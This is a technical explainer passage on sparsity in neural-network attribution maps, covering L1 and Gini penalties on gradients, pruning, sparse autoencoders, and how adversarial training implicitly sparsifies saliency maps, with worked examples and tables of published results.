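The L1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values. LASSO, a common statistical method, adds the L1 norm of a linear model's weights to its loss so that the model uses few features. The slope of $|w|$ has magnitude 1 however small $w$ gets, so an L1 penalty can push small weights to exactly zero. The slope of a squared penalty $w^2$ is $2w$, which fades as $w$ approaches zero, and the gradient of the KL term in saliency-guided training fades in the same way.

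Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, in *The Neural LASSO* (2017), applied this to the input gradients of a network with $K$ classes, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = H(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \hat{y}_k\Big\|_1,$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy between labels and predictions. The gradient is the same one that the mask-based penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons* uses, but here every feature pays for its gradient, and nobody has to say which features are irrelevant.

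Ross and colleagues measured sparsity by counting "effective" features, those whose gradient is at least a tenth of the largest gradient for the same example. The table gives the average count on six datasets. For the first four, performance is the ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For the two image datasets, it is accuracy.

| Dataset (number of features) | Effective features, ordinary → penalized | Performance, ordinary → penalized |
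|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (49) | 8 → 2 | 0.943 → 0.994 |
| Income from census data (89) | 35 → 9 | 0.905 → 0.910 |
| Death from sepsis (47) | 35 → 20 | 0.708 → 0.827 |
| Newsgroup posts (5,000) | 4,167 → 35 | 0.900 → 0.820 |
| MNIST (784) | 408 → 166 | 99.3% → 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072) | 1,472 → 1,432 | 80.9% → 79.3% |

The penalty helped most on the small tabular datasets, where the network trained without it had probably overfitted. On the newsgroup posts, it discarded words that the classifier needed. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and left the maps almost as diffuse as before.

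Only the synthetic dataset has a known answer. Each example belongs to one of six regions, which determines the two features whose product gives the label its sign. An average of two effective features matches that number, but the prediction also depends on the region, which the network can identify from six indicator features, one of which is raised by 10. Changing that indicator slightly doesn't affect the prediction, so its gradient can be close to zero. If it were reset to its usual range, however, the network could no longer determine which two features to multiply. A map with only those two features therefore describes the gradient correctly but omits the indicator, which the prediction also depends on.

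### What the Gini index rewards

Erion and colleagues object that attributions can have a low L1 norm without being sparse. If one model puts weight $w$ on a single feature and another puts $w/(2p)$ on each of $p$ features, their L1 norms are $w$ and $w/2$, so the penalty favours the second model even though it uses every feature. They instead maximize the Gini index of the attributions $a$, $G(a) = \sum_{i,j}|a_i - a_j| \,/\, (2p\sum_i a_i)$.

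For the four scores $(8, 1, 1, 0)$, the differences between the six pairs are 7, 7, 8, 0, 1 and 1, which sum to 24. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 48. The denominator is $2 \times 4 \times 10 = 80$, so $G = 0.6$. Four equal scores give $G = 0$, because no pair differs. If one feature has the entire total, as in $(10, 0, 0, 0)$, then $G = 60/80 = 0.75$, the maximum for four features. For $p$ features the maximum is $1 - 1/p$, or 0.9987 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

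Multiplying every attribution score by ten turns $(8, 1, 1, 0)$ into $(80, 10, 10, 0)$, which raises the L1 norm from 10 to 100 but leaves the Gini index at 0.6. During training, a network can therefore lower an L1 penalty, but not a Gini penalty, just by shrinking all its attributions. If it divides all its class scores by ten, their gradients shrink tenfold, while the predicted class and the ranking of the features stay the same. The network also becomes less confident, which the task loss may or may not prevent. In preliminary experiments, Ross and colleagues noticed that their penalized networks were less certain of their predictions.

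The two penalties also treat the top feature differently. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and write $a_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th. The derivative of the index is then

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial a_{(k)}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i a_i}\left(\frac{2k - p - 1}{p} - G\right).$$

For $(8, 1, 1, 0)$, the derivative is $+0.015$ for the 8 and $-0.135$ for the 0. The two tied scores have no exact derivative, but averaging over their two ranks gives $-0.06$ each. A Gini penalty therefore raises the leading score and lowers the others, whereas an L1 penalty lowers all of them, including the most important. However, a Gini penalty reinforces the leading feature even if it is the wrong one, and only the task loss can correct this.

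The index ignores scale, so it does not penalize large scores. Erion and colleagues tried adding an L1 term to keep the scores small and found no significant change in sparsity or performance. This may be because of completeness, which requires expected gradients to sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction and so already ties their size to the output.

### Few features per input, few features overall

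Sparsity can describe a single map or a whole model. A model is locally sparse if few features matter for each input, and globally sparse if few features matter across the dataset. Erion and colleagues penalize a lack of global sparsity. They first average the absolute attributions over all $n$ examples,

$$\bar\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} |\phi_i^{\ell}|,$$

and then compute the Gini index of the averages.

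Suppose a model uses a different single feature for each of four patients. Each patient's map has the maximum Gini index of 0.75, but the global index is 0 because the features' average attributions are all equal. The synthetic dataset with six regions has a similar structure. Ross and colleagues present local sparsity without global sparsity as an advantage, because it keeps explanations short while letting the network use different features for different inputs.

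The reverse case, in which a model is sparse on average but gives diffuse maps for some inputs, is rarer because a feature that the model never uses can't appear in any map. It can still happen because inputs with large scores dominate the average. If one patient's map is $(10, 0, 0, 0)$ and another's is $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, the averaged scores have a Gini index of 0.72, although the second map is perfectly even. With expected gradients, scores often have a small total when a patient's predicted risk is close to average, so a globally sparse model may give diffuse maps for these patients.

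A hospital that wants to order fewer lab tests needs global sparsity, while a doctor who reads one map at a time needs local sparsity. Global sparsity over pixels makes little sense for photographs, because the object can be anywhere and a network that always relied on the same few positions would miss it. For images, Erion and colleagues instead penalised differences between neighbouring pixels' scores, which produces smooth maps rather than sparse ones. At the strength they chose for CIFAR-10, this penalty cut accuracy from 93% to 85%.

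The L1 norm cannot tell the two kinds apart. Adding up the averaged scores gives

$$\sum_i \bar\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell}\sum_i |\phi_i^{\ell}|,$$

which is simply the average L1 norm of the individual maps. In the example of the four patients, an L1 penalty would charge the same amount if all four relied on a single shared feature. This affects how to read the experiment that follows, where an L1 penalty on gradients competes on global sparsity without specifically asking for it.

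### Predicting survival from 100 patients

Erion and colleagues tested the Gini penalty on NHANES I, an American health survey from the 1970s. The data cover 13,000 people and 35 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, which become 118 features once each category has its own column. The task is to predict whether a person was still alive ten years later. To imitate a shortage of data, they trained a three-layer network on only 100 people, tuned the strength of the penalty on another 100 and tested on everyone else. They repeated this with 200 random draws. They compared the Gini penalty with alternatives including L1 penalties on the weights, L1 and Gini penalties on the input gradient, and no penalty.

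The Gini penalty on expected gradients beat each of these on both ROC-AUC and global sparsity. The table gives paired t-statistics for its lead over some of them, where a larger value means a larger or more consistent lead across the 200 draws.

| Competing penalty | Lead in ROC-AUC (t) | Lead in sparsity (t) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| L1 on input gradients | 18.3 | 40.0 |
| Gini on input gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
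| L1 on expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
| L1 on all weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |

Dividing a t-statistic by $\sqrt{200}$ gives the average lead in units of its own standard deviation. The lead in ROC-AUC is 1.6 standard deviations over no penalty but only 0.3 over the L1 penalty on all weights. On a typical draw, then, the L1 penalty, which is older and needs much less computation, does nearly as well or better. The middle rows suggest that moving from L1 to Gini closes most of the sparsity gap, while moving from input gradients to expected gradients does more to improve the predictions. This reading is rough because a t-statistic depends on both the size of a lead and how consistent it is across draws.

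The experiment measured prediction and sparsity but not faithfulness. Nobody checked whether removing a top-ranked blood test from a patient's record changed the prediction more than removing a low-ranked one. The sparsity score is the Gini index of the global attributions, which the winning penalty maximizes, so its higher score mainly confirms that the optimization worked. The gain in ROC-AUC is more informative, because better predictions for new patients mean that the penalty changed the network's behaviour and not only its maps.

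Erion and colleagues ran tests of this kind to compare attribution methods, but on separate models and synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients narrowly beat integrated gradients on most of the 18 measures. The plain gradient did no better than random on measures that depend on the sign of a feature's effect, but considerably better on measures that ignore it. These results support the choice of attribution method, but they do not show whether the penalized survival models have more faithful maps than the ordinary ones.

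### A cheaper attribution for the same penalty

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, repeated the survival experiment with an attribution that costs one backward pass. They removed the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$ too, so the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input. The integral in integrated gradients then disappears:

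$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha x)\,d\alpha = x_i\,g_i(x).$$

Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, the share of images whose correct class was among the top five predictions fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, an early image network, and from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50.

On the survival data, again with 200 draws of 100 patients, the new attribution gave a higher ROC-AUC than three alternatives that require similar computation: the input gradient, the gradient of the log output and expected gradients with a single baseline. Expected gradients needed about 32 baselines to match it and did slightly better with more. On a ResNet-50, 32 baselines took about 130 times as long per training step. The figure of 32 may be slightly too high, because Hesse and colleagues tuned the penalty strength for expected gradients with one baseline and used the same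 value with more baselines.

The survival experiment compared the methods on ROC-AUC alone. Hesse and colleagues reason that a penalty works better if its attribution reflects the model more faithfully, and they support this with a masking test. They blurred the pixels of ImageNet photographs from the least to the most supportive and measured how high the class score stayed. For an AlexNet without biases, the new attribution and full integrated gradients both scored 7.38, expected gradients with one baseline 5.41, the plain gradient 3.87 and a random ranking 3.81. But when they blurred the pixels with the highest absolute attribution scores first, the plain gradient did best. These networks had no sparsity penalty, so here too no model with the penalty was tested for faithfulness.

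### Sparse maps that hide something

A map can be sparse because the attribution method overlooks features. In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) wanted to explain why a classifier chose one class over another, such as why it read a digit as 0 and not 6. They trained an image generator to turn the 0 into the most similar realistic 6, which they used as the baseline for integrated gradients. They also tested the customary black baseline, which produced maps about as sparse as those of the best methods. They suspected that these maps were sparse because they hid key features.

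The suspicion is consistent with the mathematics, because black pixels always score zero against a black baseline. Part of the evidence that a digit is not a 6 is a missing stroke, which appears as black pixels. The results in the next table are also consistent with the suspicion. The table compares the Gini index with a faithfulness score that changes one feature at a time and measures the effect on the output. Each row covers a single classifier, and expected gradients draws its baselines from the rival class.

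| Dataset (Gini / faithfulness) | Black baseline | Generated baseline | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.909 / 0.182 | 0.919 / 0.280 | 0.827 / 0.407 |
| House numbers | 0.606 / 0.017 | 0.783 / 0.270 | 0.615 / 0.548 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.565 / 0.005 | 0.626 / 0.027 | 0.522 / 0.054 |

Expected gradients has the highest faithfulness on all three datasets and the lowest sparsity on two. But when Shih and colleagues tested faithfulness by altering the top 100 features together, the generated baseline did best on MNIST and the house numbers. The black baseline did worst of the three on every dataset in both tests, even though its Gini index was fairly high.

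The Gini index ignores position, so a compact patch scores the same as those pixels scattered across the map. A few very large values can also dominate it. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an attribution method whose maps score well on the index because of isolated spikes, even though the area around the spikes contains fine-grained noise. Entropy and file-compression measures gave better scores to maps that had no such spikes and less background noise.

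Sharper maps can also leave out context that the network uses. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that gave tighter maps of the signing hand, and reports that the tighter maps were less faithful. When the network was given only the region they highlighted, its confidence dropped by 97.4% on average.

### Sparsity and faithfulness in pruned networks

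Maps can become sparser without a penalty on them. Adversarial training has this effect, as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms. So does pruning, which deletes a network's smallest weights. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. They deleted between 10% and 70% of the weights, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% throughout.

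Unlike the survival experiments, this one measured sparsity and faithfulness on the same networks. Suwal and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index of each map. They measured faithfulness by replacing the top-ranked pixels with values estimated from their neighbours and recording how fast accuracy fell.

| Attribution | Sparsity peaks at | Faithfulness peaks at |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | About 10% pruning | 20% pruning |
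| Integrated gradients | About 20% pruning | 50–70% pruning |

Sparsity and faithfulness improve more or less together for the input gradient, but not for integrated gradients. The integrated-gradients maps were sparsest at 20% pruning, where they were no more faithful than the unpruned network's maps and in places slightly less so. Their faithfulness improved only with heavy pruning, when the example maps looked noisier again. Choosing the pruning level by the Gini index would therefore have produced a network with no gain in faithfulness. These results come from one architecture on one small dataset, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between the pruning levels at which sparsity and faithfulness peak.

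*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports results for vision transformers that were pruned and then distilled, meaning that the pruned network learned to imitate another network's outputs. This improved the insertion score relative to random maps by 0.05 with 70% of the weights removed and by 0.03 with 90% removed. But when divided by the network's confidence in the intact image, the insertion score was lower than the unpruned network's, so part of the apparent gain may come from higher confidence.

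### Sparsity penalties in language models

In language models, recent work has applied sparsity to the connections between internal components more than to the input words. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, penalize the L1 norm of a gradient inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. Farnik and colleagues train one for the input of a layer and one for its output, and add a penalty on the Jacobian $J$, the table of derivatives of each output latent with respect to each input latent:

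$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{in}} + \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{out}} + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|.$$

The first two terms measure how well the autoencoders reproduce the activity, and $k$ is the number of latents active at once. With $k = 32$, at most 1,024 entries of the Jacobian can be nonzero, which keeps the computation manageable.

The penalty changes only the features used to describe the language model, not the model itself. On Pythia-410m, a small open model, it made the Jacobian much sparser with a slight loss of reconstruction quality. The Jacobian was also sparser for the trained model than for a copy with random weights, and the penalty made a bigger difference for the trained model, so the sparsity seems to reflect something the model learned.

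Farnik and colleagues also checked whether derivatives predict the effect of larger changes, a check missing from the survival experiments. A small derivative only guarantees that a small change has little effect, so they lowered input latents by 1, against a typical value of 2.5, and compared the change in the output with the derivative. The two nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. They matched because most relations between latents are linear, so the slope at one point describes the whole function. Many of the remaining relations have a threshold where the output jumps, so removing a latent entirely could still matter even if its derivative is small.

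*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model itself, continuing the training of GPT-2 so that most of its attention connections, which carry information from one word position to another, switch off. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then takes 16.1 times fewer connections and 3.4 times fewer attention heads, the units that group these connections. An inactive connection has an attribution of exactly zero because it carries nothing, so these zeros need no separate test of faithfulness. Knowing in advance which connections are inactive also cuts the time to trace one prediction through the model from several hours to several minutes.

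## Adversarial training as an implicit sparsity penalty

Adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser even though its loss contains no attribution. Its purpose is to protect networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs with alterations too slight for a person to notice but large enough to change the prediction. At each training step, an attack searches for the alteration $\delta$ that raises the loss most within a small budget $\varepsilon$, and the network then learns from the altered input:

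$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The norm $\|\delta\|$ determines which perturbations count as small. The sparsity comes from the usual choice, the $L_\infty$ norm, which lets every feature change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once.

### What a weak feature costs

Take a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$ and labels $y = \pm 1$. Its margin, $y\,w\cdot x$, is positive when the classification is right. An alteration changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, and because no $|\delta_i|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$,

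$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big| \le \sum_i |w_i||\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The attack reaches this limit by moving every feature the full distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin, with $\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$. The worst-case margin is therefore $y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so adversarial training penalizes the L1 norm of the weights even though the loss has no explicit L1 term.

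The penalty depends on the attack's budget. If the attack can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$ (an L2 budget), the margin falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. In general it falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta$ is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. The dual of $L_\infty$ is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

Let $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y\,x_i]$ be the strength of feature $i$, meaning how closely it follows the label on average. The feature adds $w_i a_i$ to the average margin, and an $L_\infty$ attack with budget $\varepsilon$ subtracts up to $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so the feature can raise the average margin under attack only if its strength exceeds $\varepsilon$. Suppose two features have strengths 0.5 and 0.05, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The table gives the average margin with and without the weak feature.

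| Weights | No attack | $L_\infty$ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Without an attack, the weak feature helps because it adds 0.05. Under the $L_\infty$ attack, it still adds 0.05 but lets the attack subtract 0.1, so the classifier does better without it. Under the $L_2$ attack, the feature helps again if its weight is small, because the $L_2$ norm of the weights, $\sqrt{4 + w_2^2}$, hardly grows while $w_2$ is small, and so the attack gets barely any stronger.

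Weak features can add up, however. A hundred features of strength 0.05, each with weight 0.4, contribute 2.0 to the average margin, twice as much as the strong feature. The $L_\infty$ attack subtracts 4.0, so adversarial training discards all hundred. This is one reason adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### One-layer networks

Average margins are only a rough guide, because the loss weighs badly classified examples more heavily than well classified ones. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, take this into account for one-layer networks with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. They write the loss as $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$ and shift each feature so that its average is $a_i$ in one class and $-a_i$ in the other. Suppose feature $i$ is independent of the others within each class and has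 a nonzero weight. Then one step of adversarial training, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weight on average by an amount $\bar\Delta_i$ that satisfies

$$\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,\bar\Delta_i \le \bar{g}'\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,a_i - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\bar{g}' \ge 0$ is the average slope of the loss on the altered inputs. A negative right-hand side means that the weight shrinks. In the example, the limit is $+0.4\,\bar{g}'$ for the strong feature and $-0.05\,\bar{g}'$ for the weak one. With no attack, $\varepsilon$ is zero and both limits are positive. If the weak feature's weight is exactly zero, it grows at first, by $\bar{g}'a_i$, and later steps push it back, so it should hover near zero.

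The theorem describes only a single average training step, because Chalasani and colleagues considered the final weights too hard to analyse. It also assumes that features are independent, which is a strong assumption for photographs, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other. The theorem allows for groups of dependent features, but then it controls only their weighted average.

Sparse weights lead directly to sparse maps in these models. For a one-layer network $F(x) = A(w\cdot x)$ with baseline $u$, integrated gradients reduces to

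$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \big[F(x)-F(u)\big]\,\frac{w_i\,(x_i-u_i)}{w\cdot(x-u)},$$

so a feature with zero weight gets a score of zero.

A second theorem links adversarial training to stable attributions. Apply integrated gradients to the loss instead of the class score, and use a nearby input $x'$ as the baseline. The attributions then divide the difference in loss between the two inputs among the features. For the same class of models,

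$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) + \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\mathcal{L}}(x,x')\big\|_1 = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y).$$

The left side is ordinary training with a penalty on large attributions between neighbours, and the right side is adversarial training. They are equal because the worst attack moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss. All the attributions then have the same sign, so by completeness their absolute values add up to the total increase in loss. For example, if the attack lowers an example's margin from 1.05 to 0.75, the logistic loss rises from 0.300 to 0.387. With weights of 2 and 1, the attributions have absolute values of 0.058 and 0.029, which add up to the increase of 0.087.

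Chalasani and colleagues first define stability by comparing the maps of $x$ and $x'$ against one fixed baseline, which is the more natural definition. They then replace it with the definition above on intuitive grounds, so the equality is exact only for the definition above.

Their experiments go beyond one-layer models. The table compares adversarial training with ordinary training plus an L1 penalty on the weights. For each method, it gives the rise in the average Gini index of the integrated-gradients maps and the loss of accuracy in percentage points, both relative to ordinary training alone. The models are convolutional networks for the three image datasets and logistic regression for the last two datasets, which concern edible mushrooms and spam emails.

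| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy loss, adversarial | Accuracy loss, L1 on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For logistic regression, adversarial training and an L1 weight penalty work about equally well, as the theory suggests, since both shrink the L1 norm of the same weights. For the image networks, the weight penalty is much less effective than adversarial training. A deep network's gradient depends on the input as well as the weights, and for a small budget $\varepsilon$ the attack raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_1$. Adversarial training therefore acts more like the L1 penalty on input gradients in *The Neural LASSO* than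 an L1 penalty on weights.

### Two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They study a variant of adversarial training that minimizes the sum of the ordinary loss, the average distance an attack can push the output towards the wrong class, and weight decay (a squared penalty on the weights with strength $\lambda$). The first two terms add up exactly to the adversarial loss if the loss is $|f(x)-y|$ and both labels and outputs lie between 0 and 1, and approximately for other losses.

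The theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples and hidden units grows without limit while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero in proportion. The trained networks then approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. (Strictly, some subsequence of them does.) If several classifiers tie for the lowest loss, the limit is one that minimizes

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}},$$

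where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\varepsilon$. The Barron norm $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures how large the weights must be for a two-layer network to represent $f$. In plain words, training picks the classifier with the best balance of small L1 gradients and low complexity from among the most accurate ones.

The proof assumes that there are only two classes, that the data have a continuous density that is positive throughout a bounded region, and that training finds very nearly optimal weights. It also requires that the budget $\varepsilon$ not shrink too fast. For example, $\varepsilon = n^{-1/3}$ is slow enough with $n$ examples and $n$ hidden units. Finally, some network of infinite width must attain the lowest expected loss.

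The tie condition limits what the theorem explains. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is strictly convex, so when the data cover the whole region, no two different functions can share the lowest expected loss. In the limit, the gradient penalty then does not affect which function is learned. Ties can occur with the loss $|f(x)-y|$ where both labels are equally likely. In practice, people train with a fixed budget, which lets the penalty reduce accuracy in exchange for smaller gradients, and the theorem does not determine the size of this tradeoff.

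Lunk and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a two-feature dataset. They assigned labels at random inside a central square, so the data don't determine where the class boundary should run there. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary in the square, while training against $L_\infty$ attacks produced one with stretches parallel to the axes. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so one of its two entries is zero along those stretches. Training against $L_2$ attacks produced a simple but roughly diagonal boundary, where neither entry was zero.

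They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per $L_\infty$ budget and examined existing ResNet-50 models for ImageNet. As the budget grew, the L1 norm of the input gradient fell and more of its entries lay below any fixed threshold. Even small budgets, which left accuracy close to that of ordinary training, had this effect. Very few entries were exactly zero, so "sparse" here means that most are tiny.

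Because the L1 norm and fixed thresholds depend on scale, Lunk and colleagues also used Hoyer sparsity, which, like the Gini index, does not:

$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(v) = \frac{\sqrt{d}-\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}.$$

The Hoyer sparsity of $d$ scores runs from 0, when all have equal size, to 1, when only one is nonzero. For example, the scores $(8, 1, 1, 0)$ have a Hoyer sparsity of 0.77. It rose with the $L_\infty$ budget on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On the two-class task of telling frogs from ships, two-layer networks scored about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the three-term loss.

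Neither weight decay nor L2 attacks made gradients much sparser. Stronger weight decay hardly changed the Hoyer sparsity of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. L2 attacks made the network more robust and changed the L1 norm of its gradients, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same and even fell somewhat at larger budgets. This is good evidence for the dual-norm explanation, because L2 attacks should also have made gradients sparse if any kind of robustness did.

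### Choosing the norm on purpose

If the attack's norm determines the gradient penalty, a developer can choose the norm to get a particular kind of map. Suppose an image consists of patches, and the attack may change each patch $P$ by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$. To first order, the loss then rises by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{P}\big\|\nabla_P\mathcal{L}\big\|_2,$$

where $\nabla_P\mathcal{L}$ is the part of the gradient inside the patch. This penalty favours gradients that vanish on whole patches, so the map should highlight compact regions instead of scattered pixels.

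One can also replace the fixed budget with a penalty for large alterations, subtracted from the attack's gain. With a penalty of $\|\delta\|_\infty^2/(2c)$ for a constant $c$, an attack of size $t$ on a linear score gains at most $t\|w\|_1 - t^2/(2c)$. The best size is $t = c\|w\|_1$, which leaves a gain of $c\|w\|_1^2/2$. The attack's size now depends on the model's weights, and training penalizes the square of their L1 norm. *Structured Gradient-Based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) takes this general approach. Lunk and colleagues describe the method as replacing the fixed budget with a regularizer that gives the input gradient the desired properties.

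A more direct method skips the attack and penalizes the gradient of the loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez did this with an L2 penalty in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The resulting maps looked much more interpretable than those of ordinary networks, and also more interpretable than those of adversarially trained ones. This comparison is based on example images, and the paper makes no quantitative claim.

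### Whether robust gradients rank features better

Sparser maps would be of little use if they concentrated on the wrong features. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the ranking with a variant of remove-and-retrain. They kept only the top-ranked share $k$ of each image's pixels, blanked the rest and trained a new network on the result. They did the same with the bottom-ranked share and compared the test accuracies:

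$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k).$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the low-ranked pixels carry more information about the label than the high-ranked ones.

The input gradient scored surprisingly badly after ordinary training. Its score was positive for simple networks on house numbers but no better than random on Fashion-MNIST. For residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative when $k$ was below 40%. Adversarially trained networks had clearly positive scores on all four datasets, and larger budgets raised them further. On house numbers with $k$ at 10%, their scores were roughly 10 to 30 points higher than those of ordinary networks.

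Training with either L2 or $L_\infty$ attacks produced these gains. In Lunk and colleagues' experiments, training with L2 attacks did not make the gradient sparser, so a better ranking probably does not depend on sparsity. This inference is tentative because the two groups trained different networks.

DiffROAR is an imperfect test of faithfulness because it measures whether the selected pixels help a new network, which may use them differently from the network that produced the map. The shape of the selected area can also reveal the class. For example, if a robust network's gradient traces the outline of a shoe, a new network can recognize the shoe from the outline alone.

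Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew the relevant features. Each image stacks two squares, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and one with a fixed pattern that carries no information. The digit is on top in half of the images. Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction. But the ordinary network's gradient highlighted both squares, while the adversarially trained network's highlighted only the digit.

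They attribute this to feature leakage, their term for when the gradient for one image also marks places where other images have their digit. When they put the digit on top in every image, ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting where the signal sits in one of several blocks. In that setting, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes by the largest possible margin and still have gradients of equal size on every block where the signal could be.

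A small version shows how adversarial training can remove the leakage. Suppose an input has five features, one of which equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, while the others are zero. The sum of the features classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for all five. An $L_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.35 reduces the signal to 0.65 and moves the other four features by 0.35 each, which turns a score of 1 into $0.65 - 1.4 = -0.75$. A robust classifier can instead ignore the first 0.35 of every feature:

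$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\max(0,\ x_i - 0.35) - \max(0,\ -x_i - 0.35)\Big].$$

Under the same attack, the four empty features contribute nothing and the score is $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.3$, which is still correct. The gradient of $f$ at the original input is 1 for the feature with the signal and 0 for the rest. Every feature keeps its weight, so this also shows that a network can have sparse gradients without sparse weights.

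The ordinary gradient in this example correctly describes the effect of small changes, because changing an empty feature does change the sum. But it is a poor guide to which features the prediction came from, since erasing an empty feature has no effect. Adversarial training brings the gradient closer to each feature's contribution by making the network insensitive to small changes where there is no signal.

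Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. They retrained networks after removing either the most or the least important pixels, and scored each gradient ranking against a random one. Scores generally rose with the strength of the attack used in training, but the plain gradient of networks trained on L2 attacks didn't follow this trend when the least important pixels were removed. More accurate networks also tended to have lower scores.

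In the same paper, Kim and colleagues offer a separate explanation for why the maps look better. They trained an image generator and measured how closely it could reconstruct adversarial examples. It reconstructed robust networks' adversarial examples more closely, which suggests that these examples lie nearer to real images. The gradient points from an image towards its adversarial example, so a robust network's gradient tends to resemble parts of real objects. This resemblance makes a map more plausible to people, whether or not the map ranks the pixels correctly.

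### Stability on the input and output side

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measures sparsity, stability and faithfulness on the same networks. When noise altered the image without changing the predicted class, the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary ones. The second kind of stability compares changes in the map with changes in the output. Relative output stability (ROS) is the largest value of

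$$\frac{\big\|(\Phi(x)-\Phi(x'))/\Phi(x)\big\|}{\|z(x)-z(x')\|}$$

over nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class, where $\Phi$ is the map and $z$ are the class scores. Lower is better. For faithfulness, the measure is ROAD, a deletion test that fills removed pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours. Higher is better. The table shows the change from ordinary to adversarial training. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

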